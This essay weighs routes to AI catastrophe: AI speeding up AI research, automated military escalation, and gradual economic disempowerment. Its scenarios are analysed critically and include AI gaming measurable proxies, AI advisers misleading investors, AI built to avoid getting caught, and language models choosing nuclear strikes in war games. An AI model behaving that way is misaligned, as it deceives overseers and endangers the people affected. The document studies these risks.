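Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

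Anthropic ran this test on its own models and warns that the result isn't a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The human figure also stops at eight hours, so we can't tell how far a person would get in a week. But every model faced the same task, and a rise in the multiple from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a steep improvement.

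In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people working normal hours for a week put in perhaps a tenth of that time. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

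In both experiments, the AI could try something, look at the score and try again. Much of AI research works this way. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, Klainerman's point that people supply the ideas behind major advances may matter little over one year but a great deal over ten years.

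### Deciding what to try

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and here the evidence for E1 is much weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

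Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. So the models were getting better at avoiding a colleague's mistakes, but a researcher who always took their advice would often have swapped a good plan for a worse one.

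Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% fits that suggestion, though Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence on judgment is still narrow.

### How a tenfold speed-up becomes 1.8

Engineers use *Amdahl's law* to calculate how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a research project takes ten hours, five for running experiments and five for deciding what to run and what the results mean. If AI makes only the experiments ten times faster, they take half an hour and the project takes 5.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster than before.

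Making the experiments a hundred times faster would raise the overall speedup only to 1.98 times, and no further gain in their speed could bring it to 2. But if AI also took over half of the deciding, at ten times human speed, the project would take 3.25 hours and be about 3.1 times faster. Once AI is fast at one part of the work, giving it another part helps more than making it faster still, which is why the evidence about judgment matters so much.

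Anthropic ran into the same problem with its own software. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and the volume of code made human review a bottleneck. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can raise the output of code only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If that work took up half of an engineer's time, output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce code they would once have considered not worth the effort. In one case, Claude made over 800 useful fixes that nobody would have made without it, since the supervising engineer estimated they would have taken a person four years.

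### What developers gain

Researchers have also tried to measure how much AI helps people who write software or do technical research:

| When and who | Measured by | Method | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 experienced developers | METR | Randomised trial | 19% slower |
| Late 2025, developers | METR | Randomised trial | 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast |
| February to April 2026, 349 technical workers | METR | Their own estimates | 3 times as fast; work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much |
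| March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff | Anthropic | Their own estimates | About 4 times the output |

The early 2025 trial, which people still cite as evidence that AI slows programmers down, was small and tested tools that are now long out of date. Its lasting lesson is about self-reports, since the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The late 2025 figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and METR thinks they are too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. For example, someone who hates working without AI is unlikely to volunteer for a trial that may take it away.

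In a survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. People reported much smaller gains in value than in speed, and value is closer to what E2 requires.

Even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 40-point error, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had overstated the gain. Anthropic also expects its staff's fourfold estimate was somewhat too high. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's staff survey was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence about risk.

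### Progress at one company

One way to test E2 is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve, rather than productivity. METR staff did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

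The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

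Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the conclusion unsurprising, but grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, a reading that the unreleased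 models rule out.

The index also favours the kind of work AI does best, because benchmarks need answers that somebody can score. If judgment is improving more slowly than execution, the index will exaggerate how fast AI is approaching E1. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks.

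A company can reach this point without its models being dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Has self-improvement levelled off?

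In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi claimed that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. He also argued that progress had shown no sign of accelerating and that companies were achieving it by using ever more computing power. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, similarly called full recursive self-improvement a "currently theoretical vision", though they expected AI to surpass people eventually.

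Later measurements contradict El Louadi on acceleration. METR tracks how long a task takes a person, for software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. It rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours two years later. METR's work at Anthropic also counts against the claim that computing power explains everything.

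El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns was weak even in 2025. He points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold. But no model can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

He was right that no AI had carried out sustained self-improvement on its own. That was still true when Anthropic published its account, where it wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". The gains since then have come from people and AI working together, so we can't infer from them whether a loop without people would level off. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall soon, but admits that its curves may turn out to be S-shaped. One year of acceleration can't rule that out, just as faster population growth in the 1950s didn't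 rule out the later slowdown.

### What a doubling implies about returns

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much help researchers would need to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study at Anthropic.

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. If only software speeds up, its pace has to more than double for overall progress to double. If half of past progress came from software, for example, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the standard model where each can partly replace the other, research labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate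 to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which is close to the estimate, but given the record of such self-reports, the agreement is only mild support. If the estimate is right, a tenfold increase in research labour doubled overall progress, so most of the extra effort went into overcoming other limits.

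In one version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, extra researchers were useless without more compute to run experiments. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, that version can't have been right there, unless the company had spare compute.

A dramatic acceleration in software progress doesn't prove that returns to research are above the threshold for an explosion. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten once and then gives no further help. On Cotra's assumptions, software progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast. But in the earlier example with β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 29% slower, because ideas get harder to find. After three doublings, progress would be only about 12% faster than before AI arrived. Anyone who measured it early on would have seen the acceleration, even though each improvement was already making the next one slower.

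A large speed-up on a single task is even weaker evidence, because it may not speed up research as a whole by much. The threshold also applies when computing power stays fixed, but Anthropic's kept growing. To show that E2 holds, someone would have to measure AI's contribution repeatedly, find that it keeps rising as easy ideas run out, and separate it from the effect of extra computing power.

### From a doubling to a date

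In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned METR's estimate into a forecast for the AI Futures Project. They calculate that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, where 0.8 is METR's 80%. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 at under 4%.

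They then estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
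| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

All of them now think that AI will probably reach this point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a little more cautious, predicting in *Import AI 458* that AI will be able to design its own successors by December 2028.

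The agreement between the dates in the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods start from METR's estimate and others use Anthropic's figures. If the true speed-up is nearer to 1.3, several of the dates will move together. The full model also relies on a doubtful assumption about judgment. In a typical run that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research judgment already equals a median human researcher's by September 2026. Anthropic's published tests give only weak support for that, since the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time when the researcher had already chosen well, though newer models may do better. When Lifland and colleagues also assumed that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, the model gave later dates.

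The straight-line estimate passes a version of the removal test, because it gives a date in 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration from automation. E1 could therefore become true within about a year even if E2 failed from now on. AI could then do AI research without people, but how far it would surpass us, and how soon, would still depend on the returns to research.

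## Checking the military route

We don't have to know the returns to research to judge the military route, because it would work just as well with AI that never surpasses us. Hawking came close to this route when he asked what a military Flash Crash would look like, but he left it as a question. Written out, it has four premises:

- M1: Rivalry makes states give AI a larger part in the use of force.
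- M2: Speed takes decisions out of human hands.
- M3: Errors or escalation reach the most destructive weapons.
- M4: The damage is unrecoverable.

None of these requires AI that is smarter than people. For M1, AI only has to be useful to an army, perhaps because it is cheaper than a soldier or keeps flying when the enemy jams its radio. M2 requires speed, which a machine can have without being intelligent. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out in a chapter on military AI that dozens of countries have for years protected their warships with guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor. M3 requires machines that make mistakes or provoke each other, which less intelligent machines may do more often. M4 concerns warheads, smoke and harvests rather than the abilities of AI. The computer scientist Mark Bishop can therefore doubt that machines will ever really think and still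 fear armed robots.

If we remove M4, the other three premises still lead to a war that could kill billions of people, but the argument then supports only a claim of catastrophe. If we remove M1 and M2, the argument no longer involves AI, but nuclear war remains possible, as it was during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Anyone who uses the military route therefore has to show that AI adds to the existing danger of nuclear war.

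### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. Computer programs far simpler than today's AI did much of the trading. Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe when one firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* by Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at one of the two American regulators that investigated. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the share prices of 500 large American companies.

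Every minute, the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. This is sensible in a calm market, where heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers.

That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The reselling raised the trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. When 50,000 contracts traded in a minute, the program's rule was to sell 4,500, so it sold faster as real buyers became scarcer.

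Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to rise. The pause had ended the cycle without anyone finding or switching off the program that started it. That program kept selling until 2:51, but by then its sales no longer mattered.

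But the pause covered only one market. At about the same time, buyers also disappeared from the market for individual companies' shares, and some shares sold for a penny. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It recovered about two-thirds of that loss before trading ended.

No program had to break down or disobey its owner for this to happen.

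### Who would stop a war for five seconds?

Suppose two hostile states each automate the defence of a shared border. One state's drone strays across, and the other state's system jams it. The first state's system treats the jamming as a sign of attack and moves its missile launchers, which the second state's system also treats as a sign of attack. As in the Flash Crash, each system's reaction makes the other's next reaction stronger.

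The remedy for markets in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* is "deep breath mechanisms" that briefly halt trading. The exchange could impose a halt on every trader because it ran the market, and it could see every order. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, which nobody can do with a missile strike.

Armed states have no authority above them that can impose a pause, as an exchange can on traders. If two states agree to stop their weapons for five seconds and only one does, that state may lose its launchers. Both might therefore want a pause but refuse to go first.

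The substitutes are slower and depend on people. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could explain their actions before the other side guessed at their meaning. A person who has to approve an attack can also stop it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more, and after only a few minutes' thought he correctly reported a false alarm.

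The main question about M2 is whether there will still be a few minutes to act. Even on the stock market, advisers quoted in FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* worried that five seconds might be too short if important news broke. A hotline is useless during a ten-second battle between machines, but it could still stop leaders from escalating afterward.

Nuclear weapons give states a reason to resist M2. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a country with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate after being hit, so it gains little from letting a machine reply at once. A country whose few missiles are all in known places has much more to gain, since it may have to use them quickly or lose them. M2 is most plausible in conventional fighting, where drones and air defences have seconds to react, and among the weaker nuclear powers.

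### How much states have handed over

Automation in war is older than AI. Torpedoes that home in on the sound of a ship date from the Second World War. More recently, machines have become able to find more kinds of target on their own, and armies have let them do so more often.

In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to the pilot, although a person has usually picked the target. This is an example of M1, because each side jams the other's drones and so each has a reason to build drones that don't need a pilot for the last part of the flight.

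A person can also be formally in charge while doing very little. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024). He reported that a computer system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts made their own checks. If the officers' account is right, M2 was already partly true there, even though a human approved every strike.

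Maas and colleagues say that slow procurement, organisational habits and embarrassing failures also hold armies back, and note that states have agreed to limit other new weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people. They doubt that swarms of small killer robots, the danger Russell described, could soon cause a global catastrophe, because they are still hard to produce in large enough numbers and cost too much compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. They are more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces.

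In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now stated some commitment of this kind, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

These commitments cover only the decision itself, not the software used to warn a president of incoming missiles or rank the possible replies. A leader could keep the commitments and still start a war because of bad advice from that software. The commitments also don't cover a clash of conventional weapons that gives a president a reason to consider nuclear ones.

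It would also be hard to check whether anyone was keeping a stricter promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that nobody has a way to verify whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that without such a method, states could not realistically enforce an agreement on these models. A state that can't tell whether its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat first, which again supports M1.

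Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further talks, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against them. The Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

A company that sells AI to an army can also try to limit how it is used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's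 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

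The dispute is good evidence that a government will resist limits set by a supplier. It doesn't show that the Pentagon has let Claude choose targets, or that fear of a rival was the reason for the refusal. M1 is well supported for drones, targeting and planning, and much less so for the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tried out a small version of M3 by letting language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The three main studies measured nuclear use in different ways:

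| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | 150 games, each with eight nations | 0 to 0.21% of actions; about 7% for a model without safety training |
| Payne, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, each with two states | Battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of games; all-out nuclear war in three games |
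| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | Eight, American and Chinese | About 380,000 answers to single questions | Under 2% of answers about crises |

The oldest of these is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model ran all eight invented nations for fourteen days. Each nation could choose actions ranging from negotiating trade to launching a nuclear attack. Military strength rose with every model and in every scenario, although the nations could have disarmed.

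The nuclear figures are shares of all actions, and a game contained hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5's 0.21% works out at an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per game, in a scenario that began without any conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The model without safety training once generated "We have it! Let's use it" as its explanation for an attack.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more detailed game. The models played two superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and chose their moves at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be only a threat, the other de-escalated just 25% of the time.

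Two of the three all-out wars were accidents. Payne had included a rule that gave any nuclear-level move a 5 to 15% chance of going further than the player intended, and when this happened, only that player knew it was a mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war.

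The 95% figure may partly reflect the rules of Payne's game. The side that made the more violent move gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Nuclear fighting destroyed a player's forces, but that player could still win. A model that was simply good at the game would therefore escalate. The results also varied greatly with the situation. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one, though the games with deadlines also had different stories.

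Jensen and colleagues asked AI models for advice instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a real nuclear power had to decide how far to escalate. In these crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threats more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

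Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what each study counted. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rewards for escalation and opponents that retaliated probably account for much of the rest.

The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser is that its advice changes easily. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about crises, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. The language of the question may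 also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

None of these studies put human players through the same test, so they can't show that the models are more dangerous than a president. They also can't establish how often a real chain of command would fail, because a model used in practice would be one adviser among many, the army would probably have adapted it, and newer models have already replaced the ones in these games. But the games do show that a model's restraint can depend on a deadline, a scoring rule or chance. That supports M3 only if states give such models real influence over nuclear decisions.

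AI could also make war less likely. An AI warning system that made fewer mistakes than the Soviet one of 1983 would help, provided nobody installed it before it was ready. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, concluded that AI probably won't cause the next big war, though they described six ways it could.

### Could humanity recover?

If M1 to M3 are all true and the missiles are launched, most of the deaths would probably come later, from hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

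Lili Xia and colleagues modelled this in 2022. Three of their scenarios show the range:

| Warheads used on cities | Soot, in millions of tonnes | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small ones | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 larger ones | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 larger ones | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two scenarios represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the third represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In the third, calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90% within three or four years, and the climate is disrupted for about a decade.

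The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain they now feed to animals. Many of the deaths would therefore depend on political decisions, even after a very large loss of food. After the 500-warhead war, there would be just enough food for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared equally across the world, though that much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war.

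The review *Extinction of the human species* sets Xia's estimates beside those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder results. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which looks at what people could eat after the largest of these wars, points out that there are no empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be. Xia's model leaves out emergency foods such as seaweed and mushrooms, which could save lives, but it also leaves out radiation and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could cause more deaths.

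Even in the worst row of the table, about a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people survive. Australia and New Zealand would lose much less of their food than most countries, though refugees would probably try to reach them. The evidence therefore supports a catastrophe larger than any in history, but not extinction.

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction by any means. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, summarises the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that no scenario would conclusively do so, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove this. It found that even an AI that launched all the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely fail to kill everyone. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that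 killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Two other methods looked more feasible. Several engineered diseases together might kill nearly everyone they reached, although some communities would isolate themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet too hot for people. The team thought either method would work only if an AI aimed to cause extinction, controlled the necessary equipment, and could win people's help, hide its plans and keep going after society collapsed.

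The military route meets these requirements poorly. Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but M3 describes accidents and runaway escalation. A state at war wants to survive, so it has no reason to release a disease that would kill its own people or to hunt down the last survivors on distant islands. Automated weapons would run out of fuel and ammunition.

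Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control of the world could order one part of the population to kill another, and would have billions of years to finish killing everyone. This is a fair criticism of RAND's conclusion about AI in general, but it doesn't support M4, because it assumes an AI that wants people dead and has already taken control. Both assumptions come from the explosion route (E4 and E5).

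RAND's result does not rule out M4, because M4 would also be true if humanity survived but never recovered, and the team counted only human extinction. Survivors might struggle to rebuild industry without the fuel and metal that earlier generations took from near the surface, or they might fight again each time they became strong enough. Or the winner of a war might use an automated army to rule without needing soldiers' loyalty, which would remove one of the usual ways that dictatorships end.

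Each of these would make recovery harder, but no one has shown that any would make it impossible. The billion or so survivors would include engineers, farmers and doctors, and would have libraries and plenty of scrap metal. But no worldwide industrial society has ever collapsed, so we have no record of how often one recovers. Present evidence supports a warning that the military route could lead to catastrophe. Unrecoverable collapse is possible but unproven, and extinction by this route alone is unlikely.

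## Checking the economic route

The economic route involves no war, and most people might be getting richer while it happened. It has four premises:

- D1: Competition makes firms and governments hand work and decisions to AI.
- D2: People lose the leverage that their labour, taxes and consent gave them.
- D3: Institutions stop serving them.
- D4: The loss cannot be reversed.

Hawking's answer about machine owners who keep all the wealth covers the argument only up to D3. If D4 is false, the other three premises imply a period of neglect that people eventually end.

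### A government that doesn't need its taxpayers

Most governments depend on people who work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century. It argues that this dependence may do more than elections to make states look after their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers has to build schools, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly.

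A hypothetical country raises half its revenue from taxes on wages. Its banks replace their analysts and loan officers with AI because foreign banks have already done so and charge less. Insurers and shipping companies follow, and so does the tax office, which can't otherwise keep up with them (D1). Twenty years later, wage taxes bring in a twentieth of the revenue, and taxes on AI companies bring in most of the rest. A general strike would once have emptied the treasury within weeks, but now it would barely reduce revenue. Drones patrol the streets, so the government doesn't need the goodwill of the police either (D2).

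One summer there is too little electricity for both homes and data centres. Ministers cut power to homes for four hours a day, because revenue from the data centres funds the hospitals. They also close half the universities, since employers want few graduates (D3). Voters then elect a party that promises to put people first. Its ministers find that shutting the data centres would cost them most of their revenue, that nobody remembers how to run the ports without AI, and that the largest companies could move abroad within days. They give up, as does every later government (D4).

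The step from D2 to D3 is easy to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, but democracies treat them fairly well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. A government that doesn't have to tax its people can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens take less part in politics. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still a democracy, though it taxes its citizens heavily. Even the most autocratic oil state needs human policemen and officials who could refuse an order, so no existing country is a full test of what happens when D2 is true.

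Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, would make people less poor but more dependent on the state. Citizens of the invented country used to fund the government, but with a basic income they would rely on it for money, and it could threaten to stop paying them.

### Does the AI itself have to go wrong?

Defenders of this route disagree about whether it needs misaligned goals. Kulveit and colleagues think it doesn't, because each AI could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy, the state and culture together drifted away from what people want. They include culture because AI that writes the news and keeps people company can influence what voters ask for, and because companies can spend their growing profits on changing laws and opinions.

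*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes a similar but deadlier scenario. Software that advises managers gets good enough to replace them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Customers get very cheap goods, so courts that judge monopolies by the harm to consumers find nothing wrong. By the time people realise that the firms are not working for them, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms gradually use up the farmland, the drinking water and even the oxygen.

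Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of dropping out. Both versions end the same way as the original. He concludes that correcting or closing one company wouldn't prevent the outcome, because competition would push another into its place.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition also changes what AIs are like. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, and commercial AI meets all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI not to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable illegal things, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish,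 meaning that they spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend anything.

Selection doesn't always favour ruthlessness, though. Dogs are friendlier than wolves because people kept the friendly ones, and customers can choose friendly AIs in the same way. Hendrycks answers that an AI that only appears useful will also sell. His argument therefore depends on buyers being unable to tell it from one that is useful.

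Christiano's gradual scenario in *What failure looks like* depends on a related difficulty. AI can learn by trial and error to achieve what we can measure quickly, such as a fall in reported crime, but a fall in actual crime is much harder to measure. A police force run by AI might therefore get better at discouraging complaints. Investors would still own their companies on paper, but their AI advisers would learn to persuade them that they had influence. People would notice some of these faults and correct the measures, until the corrections became too complicated for humans. Christiano thinks a country that tried to slow down would quickly fall behind its rivals.

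Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario in which, by 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for a basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Manipulation, surveillance and insecure household devices have also weakened society. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets collapse, and riots and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

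Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel fast, but it does little to support D4, because societies recovered from it. Like the military route, the scenario also leaves open whether the survivors could rebuild.

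| Version | What causes the loss | Does it need misaligned goals? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, gradual scenario | AI pursues what people can measure | Yes, though the mismatch may be hard to see | People can no longer steer society |
| Critch | Automated firms trade mainly with each other | Disputed | Extinction, as vital resources run out |
| Hendrycks | AI with weaker constraints outcompetes the rest | Yes, and competition produces them | People lose control to selfish AI |
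| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer depend on people | No | Permanent loss of influence, perhaps extinction |
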